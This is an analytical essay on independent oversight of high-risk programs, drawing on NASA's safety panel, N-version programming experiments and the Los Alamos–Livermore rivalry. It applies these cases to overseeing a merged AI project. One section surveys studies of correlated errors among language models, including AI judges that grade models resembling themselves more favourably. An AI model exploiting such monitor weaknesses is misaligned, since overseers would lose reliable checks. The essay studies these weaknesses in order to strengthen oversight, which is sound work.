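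The panel interviewed senior managers at NASA and its contractors, along with a few astronauts. It does not seem to have repeated the interviews with technicians and inspectors from which it had learned so much about overtime at Kennedy Space Center after the Challenger accident.

Many of the reviewers had helped build or run programs like the one they were judging. Charles Donlan, a consultant to the panel, had been acting director of the shuttle program in the early 1970s. Seymour Himmel had been a senior manager at one of NASA's research centers and had served the panel since 1975. Two other members had been chief engineers at the aerospace companies TRW and McDonnell Douglas. Five of the panel's 15 members and consultants had joined before Challenger was lost. Reviewers with these backgrounds were well qualified to understand the shuttle, but they had spent their careers in organizations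 where some damage on every flight was normal.

The review contains a good example of an assumption the panel took from the program. Under the new contract, United Space Alliance would classify each problem as "in-family", which it could correct without NASA's approval, or "out-of-family", which it had to bring to NASA. In general, a problem was in-family if someone had seen and resolved it before, or if it did not affect a critical safety function. The panel wanted NASA to make the final decision on how a problem was classified. But it did not object to treating past experience of a problem as a reason for less scrutiny, which is how engineers had come to accept the O-rings. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought it strange to call a violation of the shuttle's requirements "in-family".

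The contractor's safety inspectors at Kennedy reported to the manager responsible for getting the shuttle ready to launch. Several people told the panel that NASA had missed a chance to make the inspectors more independent. The panel agreed, but it did not recommend a change because another reorganization might be disruptive.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was similarly relaxed about NASA's decision to let the Johnson Space Center run the whole program again. The panel knew that people had partly blamed this structure for the Challenger accident. It explained that the structure had worked in the 1970s, when the same managers stayed in their jobs and trusted each other. Once those managers left, it said, people began to withhold information. The panel then approved the new version largely because the current managers had worked together for more than a decade and trusted each other.

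The review raised serious concerns. The panel warned NASA not to be misled by early success, because the real test would come when experienced people left. It wanted NASA to keep its own staff on the work floor, to cut tasks before cutting the people who did them, and to have an independent group audit its safety standards for the contractor. It also worried that the contract's rewards and penalties might lead the company to take unexpected risks.

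| Subject | The safety panel in 1996 | The accident board in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can stop a launch | A policy to continue, which should encourage people to report problems | NASA described it in briefings, but safety staff stayed silent |
| "In-family" problems | NASA should approve the contractor's classification | The label drew attention away from violations of the design |
| NASA inspecting less and relying more on data and audits | Little immediate effect, but some loss of independent reporting | Fewer second and third checks, and a loss of hands-on knowledge |
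| Staff cuts | Enough people for the next few years, with risks after that | NASA had wrongly assumed that contractors would make up for lost safety staff |

The review was quite reasonable as a forecast. The same people were still doing the work, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board acknowledged that the contract's effects were not obvious in the first few years. Some groups had not yet had their deepest cuts. The board reported that the number of NASA employees working on the shuttle fell by another third between 1996 and 2002, from 2,596 to 1,718. The panel had identified most of the dangers that the board later described.

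The overall verdict is harder to defend, because nobody could have known yet whether the new arrangement was safe. NASA and United Space Alliance had signed the contract on September 30, less than eight weeks before the panel reported. The panel thought it was "probably too early to make a proper judgment" about flying eight or nine times a year, because so much was changing. It could have said the same about the contract. Because it gave a verdict instead, anyone at NASA or the White House who wanted reassurance could quote that verdict and leave out the conditions.

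It is hard to tell whether the members softened their verdict to stay welcome. They depended on the Administrator for their appointments and on the program's managers for information, and they praised everyone's "sincere and deep rooted desire" for safety. Congress and the White House budget office had refused to let NASA offer departing employees at least $50,000, and the panel recommended that NASA ask again. The advice was sensible because it might have prevented disruptive layoffs, but it made the panel an advocate for the agency as well as its critic.

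Harsher language might not have worked better. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers of human spaceflight had become so sure of their own expertise that outside criticism tended to harden their views. Reviewers facing such managers may reasonably decide that mild advice is more likely to be heeded. Over time, though, they may struggle to tell whether they are being tactful or actually agree. JASON's members face less of this risk because they choose their own successors and have secure jobs elsewhere.

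### Theories of capture

Scholars have long argued that regulators come to serve the industries they are supposed to control. In the 1950s the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle in which a new commission starts out zealous, loses the public's attention, and gradually comes to protect the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler went further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot of money at stake can organize more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. More recent writers have described cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's views from people they respect or resemble.

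Cultural capture describes NASA's safety panel better than Stigler's theory does. The panel's members shared a profession and much of their experience with the people they reviewed. They had no licenses or subsidies to give out, and there is no sign that NASA rewarded them for a favorable verdict.

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite's study of government inspectors of Australian nursing homes, tested whether inspectors who had worked in the industry were easier to capture. Makkai and Braithwaite distinguished three attitudes often lumped together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with its difficulties in meeting the standards, and being reluctant to enforce them. An inspector with one of these attitudes did not necessarily have the others. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry were less tough about enforcement,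 but other effects of an industry background were limited. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on an inspector's situation than on character.

Makkai and Braithwaite's results suggest that banning everyone with industry experience would exclude many useful people for a fairly small gain. But the nursing-home inspectors they studied see many homes and can tell when one is much worse than the rest. NASA had only one shuttle program, so the panel could mostly just compare the program with its own past. If a government merged the AI labs, its overseer would also have only one program to watch, and would probably be more vulnerable to capture than the nursing-home inspectors.

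Long service does not always make people compliant either. Richard Blomberg, who gave Congress the stark warning of 2002, had worked with NASA's panel since 1987 and was its deputy chairman during the 1996 review. Those 15 years may have helped him see how far the program's safety margins had worn down. He was also in his last year on the panel, so he had less reason to care whether NASA would welcome him back.

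### An overseer that learned from Columbia

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a more encouraging example. In 2003 the Department of Energy was planning to leave more safety decisions to its field offices and contractors. The board held public hearings on the department's oversight, where the witnesses included investigators of the Columbia accident. NASA had made a similar change in 1996, and the board could now see the results.

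In May 2004 the board issued Recommendation 2004-1. It advised the department not to delegate safety decisions until it had clear criteria for doing so and knew that the people receiving the authority were competent. It also asked for a central technical authority for nuclear safety, much like the one the Columbia investigators had recommended for NASA.

The Secretary of Energy accepted the recommendation that summer. The department then named central technical authorities and gave them small staffs of nuclear safety experts. This changed how it made decisions, so the department heeded at least part of the warning. But it gave the role to senior officials who also ran programs. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had praised the Navy's reactor and submarine safety programs for not letting managers who have to worry about cost and schedule control technical requirements. Nobody can say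 whether the new authorities have prevented an accident.

The board found it easier to learn from Columbia because it had never approved NASA's decisions and had nothing to defend. The Navy also learned from a NASA accident. Between 1996 and 2003, its reactor program taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 people, while NASA made little use of its own accidents in training new engineers. An AI overseer could also study failures at other developers, but a merger would leave fewer developers to learn from.

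### Terms, rotation and outside analysts

The most obvious remedy is to replace reviewers regularly. Fixed terms, such as the six-year limit on NASA's safety panel, stop them from growing too close to the program but also waste expertise. A reviewer who needed two years to learn the job, as newcomers to the shuttle's software did, would spend half of a four-year term learning.

Frequent turnover can also make normalization worse, because newcomers tend to take current practice as their starting point. Somebody has to remember the original requirement and the reason for it. The Navy's reactor program keeps its director for at least eight years and records the reasoning behind every technical requirement. An AI overseer could keep a similar written record with few resources, and its staff could then judge each new exception against the original rule as well as the previous exception.

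Rotating staff is a compromise between knowing a program well and staying independent of it. The Navy's reactor program regularly moves its headquarters staff into field positions so that they stay familiar with daily operations. An overseer could similarly place its staff among a program's engineers, where they would get to know the program better but might make friends there. Rotating them among several programs would be safer, but that is impossible if there is only one AI project.

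Outside analysts are the most expensive remedy for structural secrecy and probably the best one. The Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research center, checks rockets for the US Air Force. In 2003 it had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Its engineers follow each rocket from the first design requirements until after the flight, and they send the Air Force a formal letter when they are satisfied it is ready to launch. The board reported that 2.9 percent of the launches they checked failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. The rockets and budgets also differed, so this is not a fair test, but it suggests that the checks were worth having.

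The corporation was equivalent to a $500 million business, while NASA's safety panel costs about $700,000 a year. An AI overseer would need funding closer to the larger figure if it had to repeat the developers' experiments. Even with that money, its analysts might have learned their methods at the same labs as the developers.

Some useful habits take little effort. Leaders of the Navy's reactor program ask for minority opinions, and when nobody disagrees, they expect managers to examine the question more critically themselves. Reviewers can also choose whom they talk to. In 1996, NASA's panel could have spent a few more days at Kennedy asking technicians whether they really felt able to stop a launch.

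## When two checks miss the same error

An overseer who has absorbed a program's assumptions will tend to miss the same faults as the program's engineers. A rival lab that learned its methods from the same papers may miss them too. A short formula gives how much protection is lost to this overlap, so we can compare a check that is too similar to the first with one that managers ignore.

### The arithmetic of a second check

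Let p1 be the chance that the first check misses a fault, and p2 the chance that the second check misses it. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is:

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

Two independent checks would both miss a fault with probability p1·p2. The rest of the formula is the penalty for being alike.

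In an invented example, a developer's own tests miss 20 percent of serious faults, and a rival lab testing the same model also misses 20 percent. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 4 percent of the faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, it adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, so 12 percent get past both, three times as many, even though the rival is equally skilled in both cases.

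In this example, an overseer whose misses are independent of the developer's, but whose findings the project acts on only half the time, does as well as a correlated rival that the developer always heeds. The overseer also finds 80 percent of faults, so the share that survives is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.12.

If both checks are equally likely to miss a fault, an independent overseer matches a rival when the project heeds it at least 1 − ρ times as often as a developer heeds the rival. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, that means at least half as often.

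Losing access makes the overseer much less useful. If it can see only half of the project's work, it finds 40 percent of the faults instead of 80, and 16 percent survive. But developers may also ignore rivals, because they dispute the finding or think the repair would cost too much. If a developer acts on only half of the correlated rival's findings, 16 percent of the faults also survive.

| Second check | Correlation with the developer's misses | Findings acted on | Faults that survive |
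|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20% |
| Independent check, always heeded | 0 | All | 4% |
| Rival lab, always heeded | 0.5 | All | 12% |
| Rival lab, sometimes ignored | 0.5 | Half | 16% |
| Overseer with full access | 0 | Half | 12% |
| Overseer that sees half the work | 0 | Half | 16% |

The records of the four bodies show that both kinds of loss happen, but they don't provide a real figure for how often the bodies are heeded.

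The two checks' errors can also be negatively correlated, so that each check tends to catch what the other misses. An overseer that deliberately looked where the developer's tests were weakest could do better than one whose errors were statistically independent of the developer's.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers once hoped to get independent checks simply by keeping teams apart. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. This makes the system extremely reliable if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

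Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers gave each program a different set so that the tests would not filter out a common fault. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program they trusted.

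Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 127. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on all of those inputs, though chance would have predicted less than one shared failure. Comparing the two would have revealed the Virginia program's failures only where their wrong answers differed.

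About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

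Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the programming process casual, the acceptance tests inadequate and the program too small to allow much variety. They also said that a UCLA experiment had found very few identical faults.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* points out that the UCLA team counted faults without testing whether its programs failed together. The team also gave its programmers a 64-page specification that dictated many of the algorithms, which left them less room to differ. The best answer to the critics was a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the study.

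The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code are a poor stand-in for professionals building a large system, but it is unclear which way this skewed the result. The student with the most real-time programming experience wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that programs that fail on the same input may still give different wrong answers. This matters more for oversight than for a flight computer. A flight computer needs a right answer to keep working, while two labs that get different results at least know that something is wrong.

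The extra versions still reduced failures greatly, even though they shared faults. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40. With independent failures the figure would have been about 1, so correlation removed most of the benefit predicted by the theory.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of 69 attempts produced a program that passed the screening tests. Of these, 27 never failed in a million cases. The other 21 failed together far more often than expected, with 429 shared failures instead of 115.

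Writing the programs with different tools helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 percent of those written with the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of those written with different tools. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program in a group made, so the worst group of three failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 times for the worst single program. But voting could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it.

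Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs, because failures at that level are too rare. The worst AI failures would presumably be rare too, so it may be impossible to measure how strongly two checks' errors are correlated in the cases that matter most.

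### How alike AI models' mistakes are

Researchers can measure the overlap in ordinary mistakes by giving many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The 60 percent figure leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so it is not a value of ρ.

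Being built by the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers surprisingly little, by about 2 percentage points in that comparison and 7 in another that covered 349 models. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when different companies had built them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend when they compared each of 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. An understaffed overseer would be tempted to have one AI model mark another's work, and this bias would make the results look better than they should.

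Both teams used multiple-choice questions, and the leading models have changed a great deal since. Researchers also dispute what such overlap means. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argued that two models may fail together simply because a question is hard. When they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that every model shared would look like a hard question. They could not tell which explanation was right for one set of 72 models, but they concluded that some of the similarity was real in a more varied set.

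A fault that both checks miss survives whatever the reason they missed it, so the reason for the overlap hardly matters when judging a second check. Suppose two checkers have never met and share no methods. Half of all faults are easy, and neither checker misses any of those. The other half are hard, and each checker misses 40 percent of them. Each checker then misses 20 percent of all faults, but both miss the same fault 8 percent of the time, rather than the 4 percent expected if their misses were uncorrelated. The correlation between their misses is 0.25.

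Faults that are hard for one check to find would also be hard for an overseer's staff, so the earlier example was generous in assuming that the overseer's misses were independent. If the two checks' misses had a correlation of 0.25 and half of the overseer's findings were acted on, 14 percent of the faults would survive instead of 12.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.39. With that correlation, n judges are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, or about 2.2 for these nine. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

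With a value of 0.39 in the invented example, about 10 percent of the faults get past both the developer and the rival. A fully independent overseer would match that rival if the project heeded it about 61 percent as often as the rival is heeded.

Copies of one model are much worse at checking each other than different models are. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between runs of the same model. With a correlation of 0.68, about 15 percent of the faults in the invented example would get past both checks.

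*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in code that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. A vote among five programs gave 44 percent of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five, the figure was below 30 percent.

These comparisons are probably the best available guide to what a merger would lose if the project built only one model. A different model is a better check than another copy, but it is still far from independent. A project that kept two competing teams, as the nuclear weapons program did with Los Alamos and Livermore, might preserve some of that advantage.

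*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports even higher figures. Spiro asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations overstate how similarly the models reason, because forecasters who all thought an event unlikely will all be wrong when it happens. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If that comparison is fair, a human reviewer might add more to an AI check than a second AI model would.

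These researchers all measured models' mistakes on test questions or small programs. A lab that examines a competitor's model also relies on its own engineers, tools and failed experiments, so the two labs could miss the same problems more or less often than models make the same mistakes. The measurements apply most directly when a lab or an overseer leaves the checking to AI.

### Why separate labs make the same mistakes

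Labs can end up with similar models without copying each other. Spiro suggests that the major models resemble each other because they learn from much of the same public internet, go through similar training on human feedback, and have similar architectures, but did not test how much each cause contributes. Goel and colleagues found that the trend toward shared mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that a different architecture might not be enough to restore variety. Developers also use existing models to label training data, which could pass one lab's mistakes on to another.

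Human reviewers may share some of these mistakes. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were too confident or too doubtful about much the same subjects as the models later were. Spiro takes this to mean that the models learned existing human biases, though the comparison covers only five subjects.

People spread methods too. Ron and colleagues point out that programmers who share training or reference material tend to misread a specification in the same way. An engineer who moves to another lab presumably brings a sense of which tests matter and which odd results are safe to ignore. None of these studies measured the effect of such moves, and people can make the same mistake without having shared an employer. In the 1986 experiment, one Irvine participant had worked as a scientific programmer for more than ten years, yet his or her program's failures coincided with those of a program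 written by a student in Virginia with no professional experience.

Different companies can build very similar models, so the number of companies is a poor measure of variety. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured variety more directly. They compressed replies from 38 models, as one would compress a computer file, and used the space saved by compressing two models' replies together to estimate how much structure the replies shared. Models with less shared structure tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for having little structure in common gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

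The gain is modest, but the method needs only the models' replies, not their code. An overseer could use it to choose which models to test with, instead of assuming that a different company's model will catch different faults.

### When a second check makes the first less careful

The formula treats each check's skill as fixed, but people may work less carefully when they know someone else will also check the work. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure.

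Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards may not improve security. A single failure can defeat several guards at once, which is a form of correlated error. Each guard may also rely on the others to stay alert, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who feel better protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security system with a growing number of guards in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of the three reasons.

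Avizienis, an advocate of N-version programming, suggested that combining several versions of a program might make the system more reliable and also save money, because developers could skip the usual verification and validation of each version. That would have been reasonable if the versions had failed independently.

Even a small loss of care can cancel the benefit of a weak overseer. In the invented example, the developers might relax because an overseer is watching, so that their own tests miss 30 percent of faults instead of 20. If the overseer is independent and the project acts on half of its findings, 18 percent of the faults survive, barely better than the 20 percent with no overseer. If the developers come to miss a third of the faults, 20 percent survive, the same as with no overseer.

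Rival labs are probably less likely than an overseer to make a developer relax its own checks, because no developer wants a competitor to embarrass it in public. An overseer's approval gives managers a respectable reason to stop looking for faults. But a developer can also relax when it has rivals, by releasing a model early and leaving outsiders to find the faults.

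## Los Alamos and Livermore as rivals in one program

If a government merged the AI labs but kept two teams building different models, it would copy an arrangement the American nuclear weapons program has used since 1952. Two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, each design the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. A third, Sandia, designs most of the rest, such as the radar and the firing system. One agency, now the National Nuclear Security Administration, funds all three.

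Los Alamos and Livermore have found real faults in each other's work while sharing a sponsor. But they competed mostly when explosive tests could settle their arguments, and outsiders caught some of the best-documented errors.

### Why the government founded a second laboratory

Livermore was founded partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) says the new laboratory was also meant to reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots among weapon designers. The government told Livermore to pursue designs different from those at Los Alamos.

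Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954. The National Academies took the failures as a sign that the lab really was trying something new. Los Alamos National Laboratory says its own scientists were gleeful about the failures. They had been annoyed since 1952, when the press wrongly credited Livermore with the first successful hydrogen bomb test.

Livermore then made its name with small, powerful thermonuclear weapons. In 1956 Teller shocked a naval conference by promising a one-megaton warhead for submarine missiles within five years. The warhead had to be less than a tenth the size of any such weapon yet built, but Livermore succeeded. The thesis *Warhead politics* notes that the two laboratories adopted different strategies even though their missions were essentially identical.

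By 2007, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), Los Alamos was responsible for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 missile warheads. Livermore was responsible for the B83 bomb, the W62 and W87 missile warheads, and the W80 cruise missile warhead.

The laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. The National Academies list better weapons as the main benefit, including lighter warheads and safer explosives. The laboratories reviewed each other's work only occasionally in those years, often after a failed test. They needed these reviews less because the United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before stopping in 1992, and each test showed whether the designers were right. Regular mutual review came later, as a partial substitute for testing.

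### How each laboratory reviews the other

The first thorough review began in 1996, when two teams, one from each laboratory with colleagues from Sandia, separately examined the W76 warhead's design, its test history and the results of later inspections. The National Academies reported that smaller reviews then replaced this approach because people found them less cumbersome.

In 2001 the government gave Livermore the job of refurbishing the W80, which Los Alamos had designed. Livermore's engineers had to understand the whole design because they would be responsible for it, and Los Alamos then reviewed their work. A rival AI lab is in a similar position to Livermore's when it uses a competitor's training method on its own model.

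The present system dates from 2008. For each warhead, a team from the other laboratory makes its own assessment with its own computer models. Federal law gives these teams access to all the old test data and requires them to do independent calculations and experiments. The law permits but does not require the agency to set up such teams.

Each laboratory's director must use a "red team", a group that challenges the laboratory's conclusions and includes experts from the other two laboratories. GAO found in 2007 that red team members could interview employees without warning their managers, but had no separate budget and could not run their own experiments.

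*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes the yearly cycle at Los Alamos, where four Livermore teams assess the B61, W76, W78 and W88.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | The weapons agency sends its instructions |
| February | The Los Alamos director appoints the red team |
| March to July | Los Alamos and Sandia circulate three drafts of a report on each weapon; Livermore sees the second |
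| April | Livermore's teams give Los Alamos staff their preliminary findings |
| August | Livermore's teams and the red team brief the Los Alamos director |
| By September 30 | The director signs a letter on the condition of the weapons |
| December | Livermore's teams deliver their written reports |
| By February 1 | The Secretaries of Energy and Defense send the letter to the President |
| By March 15 | The President sends it to Congress |

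The letter must include a summary of what the red team and Livermore's teams found. *Developing the Annual Assessment* (Wallace, 2018), by the then director of Los Alamos, states that nobody can change the letter's specifics after it leaves the laboratory. The secretaries may add comments but must pass it on intact. This is a valuable protection, because a Livermore engineer's criticism can reach the President without the weapons agency's approval. The protection is weakened because the director of the criticized laboratory writes the summary, and does so before Livermore's written reports arrive.

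### When the laboratories disagree

If the two laboratories' calculations differ, their teams look for the cause, such as an assumption that only one of them made, rather than having a referee decide which laboratory is right. The National Academies found that this process improves both laboratories' understanding of the weapons.

If the teams still disagree, the director decides what to tell the government. The commander of the country's nuclear forces writes a separate letter, with advice from a panel of mostly retired weapons experts. In its report, the panel notes any disagreements with the laboratories or the weapons agency. GAO reported that if only a nuclear test could resolve a problem, officials would tell the President and Congress immediately instead of waiting for the annual letters. All the letters are classified, so the public can't see how often the laboratories disagree or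 who turns out to be right.

### What the reviews caught and missed

The clearest known case of one laboratory refuting the other concerns the x-ray laser, a weapon that a nuclear explosion would have powered. According to the National Academies, Livermore had developed the idea and begun testing it when Los Alamos showed that it was infeasible.

In another case, near the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists reviewed the W88 and advised against building it because they thought the design was unsafe. Washington Monthly reports that the scientists were wrong and that Los Alamos took the review as an insult. A false alarm like this can waste a lot of time, and a program's managers may suspect a rival of raising one to win work. They would have less reason to suspect this of an overseer that builds nothing.

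The laboratories' work on plutonium is a better example of the value of separate methods. For years they calculated the metal's behavior under extreme pressure in fundamentally different ways and disagreed about the results. Closely comparing each approach with the data resolved some of the differences and made their warhead simulations less uncertain. If there had been only one laboratory, its scientists might not have known that the question was open.

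Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much plutonium aging mattered, and each was designing experiments to find out. Someone who had worked on nuclear fuel but never on weapons suggested a better approach, and both laboratories adopted it. Staff at Sandia missed a mathematical error in a safety signal despite in-house reviews. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found it, and the US Air Force made changes. Both cases support adding outsiders to a project even if it already has competing teams.

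The National Academies' committee looked for cases in which peer review had failed to find a problem and found no clear example. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the laboratories supplied many of the committee's examples. The United States has also not exploded a nuclear warhead since 1992, so a fault that both laboratories missed might remain undetected.

The committee also found few cases in which reviews had led to major changes of course. According to the National Academies, it attributed this to designers usually getting things right and often finding their own mistakes while preparing for an expert review. If so, a count of the reviewers' findings understates the value of the reviews. Expecting a review would make designers more careful, perhaps because they would be embarrassed to have a respected rival find an obvious mistake. The opposite danger is that people become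 careless because someone else will check their work.

Like NASA's software checkers, the reviewers could find a fault without getting it repaired. In one case at Sandia, the reviewers' results were not solid enough to persuade the production team to pay for a full solution. The Air Force and Navy have also declined to act on some findings, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead competition

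In the mid-2000s the laboratories competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was meant to be easier to build and maintain than existing warheads and to need no explosive test. As part of the selection, each team criticized the other's design at a large meeting attended by laboratory managers and officials from the weapons agency and the Pentagon.

The teams found substantial improvements to both designs. But they had not been able to discuss the criticisms among themselves first, and what some saw as public humiliation caused resentment that still existed in 2015. The agency chose Livermore's design in 2007. After JASON's critical review, Congress cut off funding before either laboratory had built a prototype, so the competition never showed whether the winning design was practical.

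The National Academies concluded that rival experts should criticize each other's designs, and have time to respond, before anyone presents the designs to the customer. Laboratory directors preferred the annual reviews because nobody wins or loses in them. The reviews do not decide who gets funding, and the findings go to the director who requested the review.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the usual argument that commercial rivals look for faults because they can profit from exposing them. The annual reviews work partly by removing that reward. Reviewers with nothing to gain may be more honest about their own mistakes, but they may also press less hard, and a director can more easily play down private criticism. An AI project could let its teams exchange criticisms privately at first, then require them to send any unresolved ones to someone above both teams.

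### How separate the laboratories are

Teams can stay different even if they share an employer. The University of California managed both Los Alamos and Livermore for more than half a century, yet the laboratories developed different cultures and computer codes. In 2015 they were still using different models of how plutonium behaves.

Los Alamos and Livermore were also becoming more alike. According to the National Academies, many staff and managers were moving between laboratories, and the Department of Energy was encouraging the laboratories to share codes and methods of analysis. Some observers feared that this would make the laboratories less independent of each other. The National Academies advised the directors to watch who sat on review panels, but that would not help much if all the available experts had learned the same methods.

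Both laboratories also check their models against the same old test results, so a wrong measurement could mislead them both. They are even less independent on the non-nuclear parts. In the 1996 review of the W76, the two teams drew their component experts mainly from the same Sandia site.

AI could make the laboratories more alike. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026), who runs the weapons agency, describes a plan to link the weapons laboratories' supercomputers and use AI to improve warhead designs. Williams gives the example of Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight. Its designers used a single commercial AI model and supercomputers at both laboratories. If Los Alamos and Livermore came to rely on the same model to check warheads, its mistakes could enter both sets of calculations, making the laboratories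 more likely to miss the same faults.

### What the rivalry costs

Two laboratories need two sets of expensive equipment. Livermore has El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and Los Alamos has Venado. In July 2026 the weapons agency announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos (Department of Energy, *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners*, 2026). A single laboratory would still need some of this spending, since the machines do different work. Each laboratory also takes part in about 800 reviews a year, which take up a lot of staff time. The National Academies thought the benefits of keeping independent teams probably outweighed the costs, but did not give a total for either.

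Competition also encourages lobbying. In July 1988 Teller took a Livermore colleague, Lowell Wood, to the White House to tell President Reagan about Wood's idea for a defense against Soviet missiles. Livermore's director joined them, according to Heppenheimer's *New Director Shifts Balance Of Power At Livermore Lab*. An AI team whose leader had similar access to the President could win support for an idea before its rivals had examined it.

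Laboratories that compete for work also have a reason to promise too much. Teller's submarine warhead fulfilled a bold promise, but the x-ray laser proved infeasible. GAO reported that the weapons agency has had to tell the laboratories not to turn their annual reports into "advocacy platforms" for particular upgrades or facilities.

Historians cited by Washington Monthly think the early rivalry was probably worth the bitterness because it gave the United States a hydrogen bomb sooner. That is a good argument that competition speeds up a program, but it provides little evidence about whether competition makes the program safer.

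### The production push since 2015

In 2015 a National Academies committee worried most about a lack of design work. The laboratories had not had a full competition since 1992, and within about a decade neither would have anyone with hands-on experience of designing and testing a nuclear weapon. The committee wanted them to compete every five years or so to design and build a prototype that would never enter the stockpile.

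The laboratories now have much more design work. Livermore is responsible for the W80-4 and W87-1, new versions of warheads it already looked after, and Los Alamos for the W93, a new submarine warhead. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that the weapons agency requested $27.4 billion for weapons work in fiscal 2027, up from $24.2 billion the year before, and that it may be planning three more designs, judging by its budget. The added work should rebuild some of the skills that good reviewers need, but GAO found that the agency had not finished analyzing what science and technology staff it needs.

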